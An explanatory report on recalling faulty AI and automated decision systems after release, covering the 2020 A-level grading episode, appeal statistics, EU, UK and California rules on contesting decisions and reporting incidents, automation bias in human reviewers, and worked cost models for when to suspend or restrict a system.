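# Reviewing and recalling AI outputs, decisions and model versions after release

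## What is recalled: model versions, outputs and decisions

A recall is the voluntary or ordered withdrawal or repair of something already released. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes, and food companies recall contaminated batches. AI systems can need recalls too. A chatbot may turn out to give dangerous medical advice after thousands of people have used it, or a benefits office's scoring program may turn out to rank claimants wrongly after thousands have lived with the results. Someone then has to find the fault, stop the system, trace what it produced and decide which settled cases to reopen.

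An AI recall involves three things: the model version, the outputs it has produced, and the decisions based on those outputs. Each is usually harder to take back than the one before it.

### Three things to take back

A model version is one fixed set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds), together with the instructions and filters its operator uses with it. A developer who changes only the instructions has therefore released a new version. Bad instructions can do as much damage as bad weights, and the remedy is similar. The developer either takes the model out of service or restores an earlier version (a rollback).

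How well a model version can be recalled depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a contracted provider controls. People send it requests over the internet without holding a copy, so the operator can cut off access for everybody at once. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for download. The developer can delete the download page, issue a repaired version and ask people to move to it, but the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

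An output is anything a system produces for someone to use, including text, scores, recommendations, and actions such as sending a payment. Switching off the model does not withdraw the outputs it has already delivered. For example, a clerk may have pasted a machine-written summary into a report and sent it to other offices, where someone may have copied a figure from it into a database without marking it as machine-generated. The developer may have a log of what the model sent out, but will rarely have a record of what the recipients did with it.

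A decision is an act, by an AI system or based on its output, that has a legal or practical effect on a person. Suppose an office stops a woman's housing benefit because a program wrongly scored her claim as fraudulent. The office can correct the score in a minute, but by the time it does, she may have fallen behind on the rent and lost the flat, and another family may have moved in.

Finality and reliance both weigh against undoing a decision, even a wrong one. Finality is the rule that a decision stands once the time and routes for challenging it have run out. Deciding the matter again after that point is called reopening, and courts and agencies allow it only on limited grounds. Reliance is what people have done because they took an output or decision to be settled. The new tenants relied on the flat being vacant, and they did nothing wrong. Reliance can build up within days, long before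 any deadline for an appeal.

The order of difficulty has exceptions. Open weights that thousands of people have downloaded are harder to retrieve than a score in a single agency's register. An agency can also reverse some decisions with one letter if nobody has acted on them yet.

### From release to compensation

A complete recall has seven steps.

1. Release: a developer or an agency puts a model version into use.
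2. Error: the system begins to produce wrong outputs. The defect may have been there from the start, or a later change in the data or instructions may have introduced it.
3. Discovery: somebody notices, and somebody with the power to act believes them.
4. Stopping the system: the operator switches it off, restricts it or rolls it back. This prevents new errors and leaves the old ones where they are.
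5. Tracing the affected set, meaning all the outputs or decisions that the defect may have made wrong. Some members of the set will be right all the same.
6. Correction: a new output or decision replaces the old one. An agency can do this case by case, or it can make a blanket correction, which changes every decision in a class without examining each case.
7. Compensation: money or other redress for harm that a correction cannot undo.

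The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. An operator who suspects an error may stop a system before anyone confirms it, and an agency that issues a blanket correction can skip much of the tracing. The harm from a delay also depends on the step. While a faulty system keeps running, the number of affected outputs and decisions grows. After it stops, the number stays the same, but people continue to rely on those outputs and decisions.

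### England's A-level grades in 2020

A well-documented case from England went through most of these steps in about a week. Students in England take exams called A levels at about 18, and university places depend on the results. Universities typically make offers conditional on certain grades. A student accepts one offer as a first ("firm") choice and may hold a second as "insurance". After results day, universities fill their remaining places through a process called Clearing.

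In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic and directed Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, to arrange grades without them. For each subject, schools supplied the grade that each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual then standardised the grades by formula, in three steps described in *A cutting re-mark* (Paulden, 2020). First, it took the school's grades in that subject over the previous three years and shifted them up or down according to how the 2020 students had done in their exams at 16. It then assigned the resulting set of grades to students in the order of the teachers' ranking. Finally, it adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep the overall results close to those of earlier years.

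If one student in ten at a school usually got the top grade, roughly the first two students in a ranked class of twenty would get it, whatever grades their teachers had proposed. Classes of up to about five students kept their teachers' grades. Those grades counted partly in classes of up to about fifteen and not at all in larger ones.

The grades came from a statistical formula. Paulden stresses that it contained no artificial intelligence of any kind, only steps that people had written by hand. The case is still a fair guide to recalls of AI systems, because the difficulties began after the grades had gone out and had little to do with how a computer had produced them. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the episode by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, also applies its lessons to machine learning and AI.

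Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers 718,276 A-level grades, of which the formula set 39.1% below the teachers' grade, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. According to Research Professional News' *But Ucas reveals record number of disadvantaged young people heading to university* (2020), 35.6% of all grades fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more.

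### Withdrawing the method

Within hours of the results being released, heads of schools and colleges protested that many of the grades made no sense. Few people could have noticed earlier, because the regulators had mostly checked results in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades, and had expected appeals to deal with any problems, the Office for Statistics Regulation found.

On 17 August, four days after the release, Ofqual abandoned the method. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised and explained that leaving schools to appeal against incorrect grades had burdened teachers and made students anxious. Every student would get the teachers' grade or the formula's, whichever was higher. The same rule applied to GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, but those results were not due until later that week, so no GCSE grades had to be withdrawn.

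People disagreed about what the error had been. The universities minister, Donelan (2020), wrote to universities that the process had produced more inconsistency and unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Two weeks later, Ofqual's chair told Parliament's Education Select Committee in a written statement that the approach was sound in principle and had failed to win public confidence while "operating exactly as we had intended it to" (Ofqual, 2020). A system can evidently need recalling without having malfunctioned. The disagreement also mattered in practice, because nobody can trace an affected set without first settling what the defect is.

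### Correcting the grades

On the narrowest view, the defect affected only bright students at schools with weak past results. Ofqual had worried about these students beforehand and estimated that about 0.2% of grades were affected, which would be about 1,400 grades if the same share applied to A-levels alone. It could not tell in advance which of those grades should be changed. On the widest view, the defect affected every grade that the formula lowered, or about 281,000.

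Neither number measures how many grades were wrong. Teachers had generally been generous, so a lowered grade was often reasonable. The formula also gave some students grades that were too high and others grades that were too low. The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* cites Ofqual's analysis that about one grade in three was wrong even in history, the most accurate subject. The true error rate was probably higher because, according to Paulden, Ofqual had tested the formula on past years using students' actual rank order instead of teachers' estimates of it. Because nobody had sat the exams, no individual grade could be checked against a correct one.

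The blanket correction made all this unnecessary. Ofqual found that, in the final count, 702,337 grades matched the teachers' grade and 15,939 stayed at the formula's higher one. Students therefore kept the withdrawn formula's grade wherever it favoured them. Schools had the revised A-level grades by 19 August, two days after the announcement. That speed owed much to luck, because every student already had a second, human grade on file and a small number of exam boards held the records. Few AI systems will have these advantages.

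Withdrawing the formula's grades made the results less accurate. The share of A-level grades at A or above ended 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, whereas the formula would have raised it only slightly. Ofqual accepted that this would affect the following year's students, who would compete for the same opportunities.

The new grades were also harder to challenge than the old ones. The Department for Education's guidance of 21 August, *Information for students about GCSEs, AS and A levels and other qualifications* (2020), allowed students to appeal against a teacher's grade only for an administrative error, or to complain if there was evidence of bias or discrimination. They could no longer appeal on the basis of a mock exam. Students who were still unhappy could sit the exam in the autumn.

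### Restoring the places

Universities had already confirmed or refused places based on the 13 August grades, and students who missed their first choice had begun to accept places elsewhere. Revising a grade did not by itself change these decisions.

UCAS (2020), which handles university applications for the whole United Kingdom, received raised grades for 160,000 students in England on 19 August. It found that about 100,000 of them already had their first choice, so nothing needed changing for them. Of the other 60,000, about 15,000 now met the A-level conditions of a first-choice university that had rejected them. Nine in ten of those 15,000 had applied to universities that ask for the highest grades, where spare places were likely to be scarcest.

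The government chose to protect existing places rather than rank everyone afresh on the new grades, because a fresh ranking would have moved the harm from one blameless student to another. Donelan asked universities to honour every offer that students had already accepted, and then to honour the offers whose conditions students now met "wherever this is possible". Students who could not be fitted in were to be offered a different course or a place the following year. A student who had accepted a place through Clearing kept it, even if someone with an earlier claim to it now had the grades.

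Protecting both groups meant making more places. The government removed its temporary limit on student numbers, lifted the caps on medicine, dentistry, veterinary science and teacher training, and promised universities extra teaching money, as it announced in *Action agreed to support students into preferred universities* (2020). But extra money could not create more hospital placements by September. Sheffield's dental school kept the places it had confirmed and set an order of priority for students who qualified late, according to the University of Sheffield's *BDS Dental Surgery* (2020). Students from disadvantaged backgrounds who had completed certain access programmes came first, and interview performance and admissions-test scores would separate candidates within a group if necessary. The rest would have to wait a year, as would anyone who met the conditions only through a successful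 appeal, even if it succeeded by 7 September.

UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020) reports that there were up to 15,000 late qualifiers across the United Kingdom. By 11 September, 87% of them had a place at their first choice, their insurance choice or a comparable university, and fewer than 10% had no place at all. The 87% overstates how many regained the places they had lost, because "comparable" means any university in the same or a higher band of entry grades. The same caveat applies to the figures for everyone with a raised grade. In UCAS's *What happened to the COVID cohort?*, 84.5% of the 18-year-olds in this group ended the year at their first choice or a comparable university, compared with 80.8% of all 18-year-old applicants in 2019.

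Delay is easier to measure. In the method note annexed to *What happened to the COVID cohort?*, UCAS counted 12,235 applicants aged 18 who had a raised grade and got onto their first-choice course only after universities had received the new results. Of these, 1,520 (12.4%) started a year late, compared with about 4% of similar applicants in each of the two previous years. UCAS attributes around 1,000 of the late starts to the regrading, an estimate it calls indicative. Most of these were at the universities with the highest entry grades. The estimate would be too high if some students chose to wait out the pandemic. The count also leaves out students who took a place elsewhere to avoid losing a year.

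## How wrong outputs and decisions come to light

Headteachers noticed problems with the 2020 A-level grades within hours, because they knew the students and had proposed grades for them. Most people who receive a decision from an AI system have nothing to compare it with. A woman who loses her housing benefit may suspect a mistake, but she cannot see how the program scored her or anyone else.

Errors mostly come to light in one of four ways. The person affected complains or appeals, someone re-examines a random sample of cases, software flags a change in the system's results, or a company reports serious harm because the law requires it. Each finds errors that the others miss.

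### Complaints and appeals

An appeal can bring out facts that the system never had. For example, a claimant may know that the second income on her file belongs to a lodger who left in March. Testing the program could not have revealed this.

Appeals can also expose a fault in the system itself. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies track the number and type of challenges to their automated systems, because a high rate may point to a flaw serious enough to justify a redesign or withdrawal. An agency that records which model version produced each decision can also check whether appeals rose after an update.

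The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors, because many wrong decisions may never be appealed. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning that they must agree to pay before the patient gets the care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports 4.1 million full or partial refusals in 2024, or 7.7% of requests. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not separate refusals made by software from those made by people, so these figures do not show how accurate the AI is.

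The success rate of appeals can measure errors only among the refusals that were appealed. Suppose insurers refuse 100,000 requests, 11,500 of those refusals are appealed, and 80% of the appeals (9,200) succeed. Even if every appeal reaches the right answer, nobody has reviewed the other 88,500 refusals. The error rate across all refusals could therefore be anywhere from 9.2%, if all the unreviewed refusals were right, to 97.7%, if all of them were wrong.

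If *a* is the share of refusals that are appealed and *s* is the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate lies between *as* and 1 − *a*(1 − *s*). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed, so a different success rate moves the range up or down without narrowing it. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 1.6% of refusals were appealed and 51.0% of the appeals succeeded, so the range is 0.8% to 99.2%.

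Even the lower end is uncertain. KFF points out that an insurer may refuse a request because a document is missing and approve it once the document arrives. The refusal was arguably correct on the evidence the insurer had at the time.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed non-urgent refusals in 2025. The 2024 figure covered all insurers and included urgent requests, so the lower 2025 figure does not show that appeals became less successful. Insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they receive, so the share of refusals appealed in 2025 is unknown. If it stayed at 11.5%, the error rate could still be anywhere from 7.7% to 96.2%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

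Success rates also depend on what happens after the appeal. In 2025 insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Neither of the other two schemes has automatic outside review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully because they expect this review. If so, part of the difference in success rates is due to how insurers handle appeals rather than to the original refusals.

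The people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. Landau and colleagues describe how hard it is for people on low incomes to contest a cut in benefits when they cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services are overstretched, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for relatives. An error that mainly affects such people can last a long time without producing many appeals. Errors in people's favour produce hardly any, because those who benefit, like the students whom the A-level formula overrated, have no reason to complain.

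### Who can demand a review

People are unlikely to question a computer's decision if they do not know that a computer made it. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, labels each automated decision as automatic and explains where to get more information and how to appeal. It automates only cases with undisputed facts and does not use machine learning to decide them. Kela can also automatically issue a proposed decision on student aid, which becomes final unless the student asks for a review. If a student does not respond, the agency cannot tell whether they agreed with the proposal or never opened the letter.

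In the European Union, the main right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article covers decisions that a computer makes alone, using personal data, with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can insist that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

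The restriction to decisions that a computer makes alone left a loophole. A credit agency could argue that it had only supplied a score, while the bank could argue that its staff had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. National courts had also begun to read the article broadly. In April 2023, in cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam appeal court found that several of the companies' processes were automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, scoring drivers for likely fraud and deactivating their accounts (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

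A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person in her position is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone is not enough. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling matters for finding errors because someone who knows only her score can rarely show where it went wrong.

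Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. It covers most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for organisations that use AI, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect and an adverse impact on the person, and systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one applies even when a human makes the final decision. But it entitles the person only to an explanation, so she needs another law to get the decision changed.

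The date from which people can use Article 86 is unclear. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amending regulation does not postpone Article 86, so the right seems to exist already. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not yet apply. Anyone who relies on the right before December 2027 could face a dispute about whether it covers their case.

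Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Organisations may now make significant decisions entirely by computer if they provide safeguards, which include telling the person about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. The tighter restriction remains only for decisions that use special category data (sensitive information such as a person's health or ethnicity), according to a summary on the legal site Chambers. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the changes are not retroactive, so anyone reviewing past decisions may have to apply the old law to some and the new law to others. A separate duty on organisations to have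 a complaints procedure starts on 19 June 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. The businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people beforehand that they use such software, explain on request how it reached a result, and generally let people opt out. A business can usually avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

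### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most of these laws treat a human reviewer as the safeguard, but experiments give mixed evidence on how well people do that job. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and about 46%.

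Training does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors knew the risks of AI better than most caseworkers would.

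Evidence from public administration is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice that contradicted other evidence when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They may still have been poor at spotting bad advice, since a reviewer who defers equally to software and to colleagues will let errors through.

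A reviewer's own skill seems to matter a lot. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the humans were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A caseworker who could not decide a case well without the software is therefore unlikely to be an effective check on it.

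Unlike a clerk who approves hundreds of scores a day, an appeal officer has some advantages over the people in these experiments, because the claimant has already objected and may have supplied new evidence. An agency can test its own reviewers by planting outputs it knows are wrong among their normal cases and counting how many they correct. It can also ask reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the computer's.

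### Re-examining a random sample

Random checks cover people who never appeal. An agency picks past decisions at random, including those in people's favour, and has someone decide each case again. A surprisingly small sample can be enough.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the agency must reduce the chance of finding none to 5%:

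(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With an error rate of 1%, *n* comes to 298.07, so the agency needs 299 cases. Rarer errors need larger samples:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an agency checks a random sample of 299 decisions and all are right, it can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. This holds whether it has made 50,000 decisions or five million, because the total hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For five million decisions, an error rate just under 1% could still mean almost 50,000 errors.

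A random sample can also measure how common errors are, which finding a single error cannot do. An agency needs at most 385 cases to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. In the Medicare Advantage example, re-examining 385 randomly chosen refusals would reveal far more about the error rate than all 11,500 appeals, because the sample would also represent the refusals that nobody challenged.

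The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this. If reviewers notice only half of the errors in the outputs they check, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the sample must grow from 299 to 598. Any estimate of the error rate will also be half the true rate, and a larger sample will not correct this.

Random checks can easily miss a defect that affects a small group. Suppose an agency's program wrongly refuses everyone with a certain kind of pension, and one claimant in a thousand has one. A random sample of 299 claimants has only a 26% chance of including anyone with that pension. If the agency checked those claimants separately, the first case would reveal the fault. Agencies can reduce the risk by sampling separately from each group they think the system might treat differently, although they may not think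 of the right group.

A reviewer also needs a correct answer to compare the decision with, and for the A-level grades there was none. In other cases there is a correct answer, but the records are missing. Landau and colleagues argue that an agency must be able to reproduce any decision that people can contest. To do that, it has to keep the inputs and the exact version of the system. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time, so the agency should also keep the original output.

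### Automatic monitoring

People can re-examine only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but software can monitor all of them. It records figures such as the share of applications refused, the average score or how often staff overrule the system, and alerts someone when a figure differs from its usual value by too much to be chance. This works well for sudden faults. If an update makes the system read every missing income as zero, the refusal rate may change within the hour.

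Smaller faults take longer to show up. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 applications a day and normally refuses 8% of them. The daily refusal rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 percentage points. To avoid frequent false alarms, the agency might set the alarm threshold three standard deviations above normal, at about 8.8%. A defect that wrongly refuses one extra applicant in 200 raises the rate to 8.5%, which usually will not trigger the alarm. Weekly averages vary less, so the agency could set a weekly threshold of about 8.3% and would probably catch the defect at the end of the first week. By then about 350 people would have received a wrong refusal.

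Monitoring totals misses some faults. If a system has been wrong since its first day, its errors are already part of the baseline. If it refuses the wrong people but the right number of them, the refusal rate doesn't change. The A-level formula was almost certain to pass this kind of check, because its last step kept the national results close to those of earlier years.

An unusual figure can also have an innocent explanation. KFF's data for 2024 show that UnitedHealth Group refused 12.8% of prior authorisation requests and Elevance Health 4.2%. But Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so each refused about 13 requests per 100 members. The federal agency that runs Medicare did not collect data by type of treatment, so KFF could not compare the insurers on that basis, and a fault that affected only one treatment could go unnoticed in the totals. The agency is piloting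 more detailed reporting this year.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to monitor the systems after release. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Each provider must have a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. A provider will often need its customers' help, because it may see only its system's scores, while a customer such as a benefits office knows which claims it later had to reinstate.

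### Mandatory incident reports

A company that learns of serious harm may prefer to keep quiet about it. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Such a breach could occur if a program discriminates against some benefit claimants. An ordinary benefit miscalculation would probably not count as a serious incident, even if it happened thousands of times.

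act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for breaches of fundamental rights. Providers must report suspected as well as proven causal links. According to the law firm Freshfields, if an organisation using the system discovers the incident and the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to that organisation. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

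These deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they don't speed up its discovery. A provider that monitors its system badly may not find out for months and can still meet the deadline. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is therefore important for incident reporting too.

Reports normally go to the national authority that supervises the market. Under the July 2026 amendments, some providers must instead report to the European Commission's AI Office. The change mainly affects companies that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It could make similar incidents in different countries easier to connect, because one office would see all the reports about a given company's system.

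As with Article 86, there is some doubt about when the duties begin. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Articles 72 and 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The amending regulation does not postpone either article, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027 or August 2028. A system already in use when those rules start is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a scoring program in the autumn of 2027 might therefore use it for nearly three years before anyone has to report its serious errors under the Act.

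California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, has a narrower reporting duty. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, developers of these "frontier" models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident focuses on catastrophic risks and physical harm, such as when a developer loses control of a model and somebody is injured. It would not normally cover wrong tax advice that a model gave to thousands of people.

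Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them, once a year from 1 January 2027. A hospital or business that uses a model involved in a reported incident may therefore not learn from the state that its past outputs need checking.

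## The costs of correcting late and of stopping too early

An agency that suspects a fault in one of its systems can lose money and do harm by acting too slowly or too quickly. While it delays, a faulty system makes more errors, and the old ones become more expensive to correct as people come to rely on the wrong decisions and evidence disappears. But if the system turns out to be sound, stopping it only makes claimants wait longer and staff work overtime on cases it would have decided correctly.

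### How delay multiplies the cost

Suppose a benefits office's program makes 30 wrong decisions a day. Correcting one on the same day costs £100, and each day of delay adds £2. If the office discovers the fault after 60 days, it has 1,800 decisions to correct. The newest cost £100 each and the oldest, which are 59 days old, cost £218 each. The average is £159, so the total is £286,200.

If discovery takes 120 days, there are 3,600 wrong decisions at an average cost of £219 each, or £788,400 in all. That is about 2.75 times the total for a 60-day delay.

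| Days before discovery | Wrong decisions | Average cost of correcting one | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 900 | £129 | £116,100 |
| 60 | 1,800 | £159 | £286,200 |
| 120 | 3,600 | £219 | £788,400 |
| 240 | 7,200 | £339 | £2,440,800 |

After *T* days there are 30*T* wrong decisions, and correcting each one costs £(99 + *T*) on average, so the total cost is £30*T*(99 + *T*). This total grows roughly in proportion to the delay when *T* is small and roughly with the square of the delay when *T* is large, so doubling a long delay almost quadruples the cost.

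Waiting from day 60 to day 120 to switch the program off and begin corrections adds £502,200. Of this, £286,200 comes from 1,800 new errors and £216,000 from leaving the first 1,800 uncorrected for another 60 days. An office that switches the program off on day 60 but doesn't begin corrections until day 120 avoids the cost of the new errors but still pays the extra £216,000.

The same figures give a rough value for monitoring and random checks that detect faults. If the office thinks there is a one in ten chance that its program has such a defect, a check that would reveal it after 60 days instead of 120 is worth up to about £50,000.

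The cost of correction rarely rises by the same amount every day. A woman who wrongly loses her housing benefit may need only a letter and a back payment in the first week. Once she has lost her flat, the office may have to find her another. The evidence for a case can also disappear all at once. Suppose the office deletes each log after 90 days, and reconstructing a case without its log costs £300 more. Discovering the error after 60 days costs the same as before, but discovering it after 120 days costs £1,058,400, because 900 of the decisions have lost their logs.

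### When to suspend on suspicion

An operator usually has to decide whether to stop a system before anyone knows if it is faulty. Let *p* be the probability that it is faulty, *B* the daily loss from stopping a sound system, and *L* the daily harm from running a faulty one, minus any good it still does.

Suspending the system is a mistake only if the system is sound, so its expected daily loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Leaving the system on is a mistake only if the defect is real, so its expected daily loss is *pL*. The operator should suspend when

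*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If running a faulty system and suspending a sound one do equal harm, the operator should suspend the system once a defect is more likely than not. If running a faulty system does nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to a 10% probability of a defect.

Suppose the benefits office's program saves £1,000 a day in staff time, whether or not it has the defect. Then *B* is £1,000. The faulty program's 30 errors cost £3,000 a day if staff correct them at once, so *L* is £3,000 minus the £1,000 saving, or £2,000. The office should suspend the program if it thinks the probability of a defect is above one third.

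That threshold falls if corrections are slow. If each new error goes uncorrected for 60 days, it costs £220, and the day's errors cost £6,600. This raises *L* to £5,600 and lowers the threshold to about 15%. *L* does not include the rising cost of errors the program has already made, because suspending the program will not slow that increase.

The threshold also depends on what replaces the program. The calculation so far assumes that the staff who take over make no mistakes. If they made ten wrong decisions a day at £100 each, stopping a sound program would cost £2,000 a day, and running a faulty one would do only £1,000 of net harm a day. The threshold would then rise from one third to two thirds.

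Some costs of stopping are the same however long the stop lasts. Suppose switching to manual processing and back costs £5,000. The office will have to pay this eventually if the defect is real, so it risks wasting the money only if the program is sound. With the original figures, the threshold becomes 50% for a five-day investigation and about 38% for a twenty-day one.

An operator may also set the threshold too high because other people bear most of the harm. If the office counts only £500 of the £2,000 in daily net harm, because claimants bear the rest, it will wait until the probability of a defect reaches two thirds. *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973) describes the same problem in accident law. A company that expects to pay for only 80% of the harm it causes will reject a safety device that costs £90 and prevents £100 of harm, because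 it saves the company only £80.

### Partial restrictions and new evidence

Operators can often choose an option between leaving a system fully on and switching it off. If a program that decides claims has a suspected defect affecting only refusals, the office using it can let it go on approving claims and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. This might, for example, prevent 90% of the net harm if the program is faulty and give up 20% of its benefit if it is sound.

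Restricting the program is better than leaving it alone when 0.9*pL* > 0.2(1 − *p*)*B*. With *B* at £1,000 and *L* at £2,000, this holds when *p* exceeds 10%. Full suspension prevents the remaining 10% of the harm but also loses the remaining 80% of the benefit, so it is better than restriction only when *p* exceeds 80%. Between 10% and 80%, restriction is the best choice. The office can therefore impose a narrow restriction on much weaker evidence than it would need for a full suspension.

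The office should revise *p* as evidence comes in. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability of a defect and then sees a jump in complaints. If such a jump is six times as likely with a defect as without one, the odds of a defect rise from 1:19 to 6:19, and the probability rises to 24%. This is high enough to justify the restriction, but too low to justify a suspension if no restriction is possible. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability to about 65%, above the one-third threshold.

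The signals have to be independent for this to work. If a newspaper article prompts 500 people to complain, their complaints are closer to one piece of evidence than to 500.

Evidence can also justify turning a system back on. Suppose a defect would make 3% of decisions wrong, and a sound program makes no errors. Staff re-examine 50 random decisions and find no errors. A defective program would pass this check about 22% of the time, so the probability of a defect falls from 65% to about 29%, and the office can restart the program. If the reviewers miss errors, the clean sample is weaker evidence that the program is sound.

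A suspended program makes no new decisions to check. The office can still test it by running a copy in the background while staff decide the real cases, then comparing the copy's decisions with theirs. It can also keep sampling old decisions.

### Checking before a decision takes effect

An agency can hold each decision until someone has checked it, instead of correcting errors afterwards. Errors that the reviewer catches then do no harm, but the check also delays every correct decision.

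Suppose 3% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, and catching an error before it takes effect saves £500 compared with dealing with it later. The expected saving is 0.03 × 0.8 × £500, or £12 per case. If waiting costs £5 a day per case, holding decisions for review saves money only if the hold lasts less than 2.4 days. If the review also costs £4 in caseworker time, the limit falls to 1.6 days.

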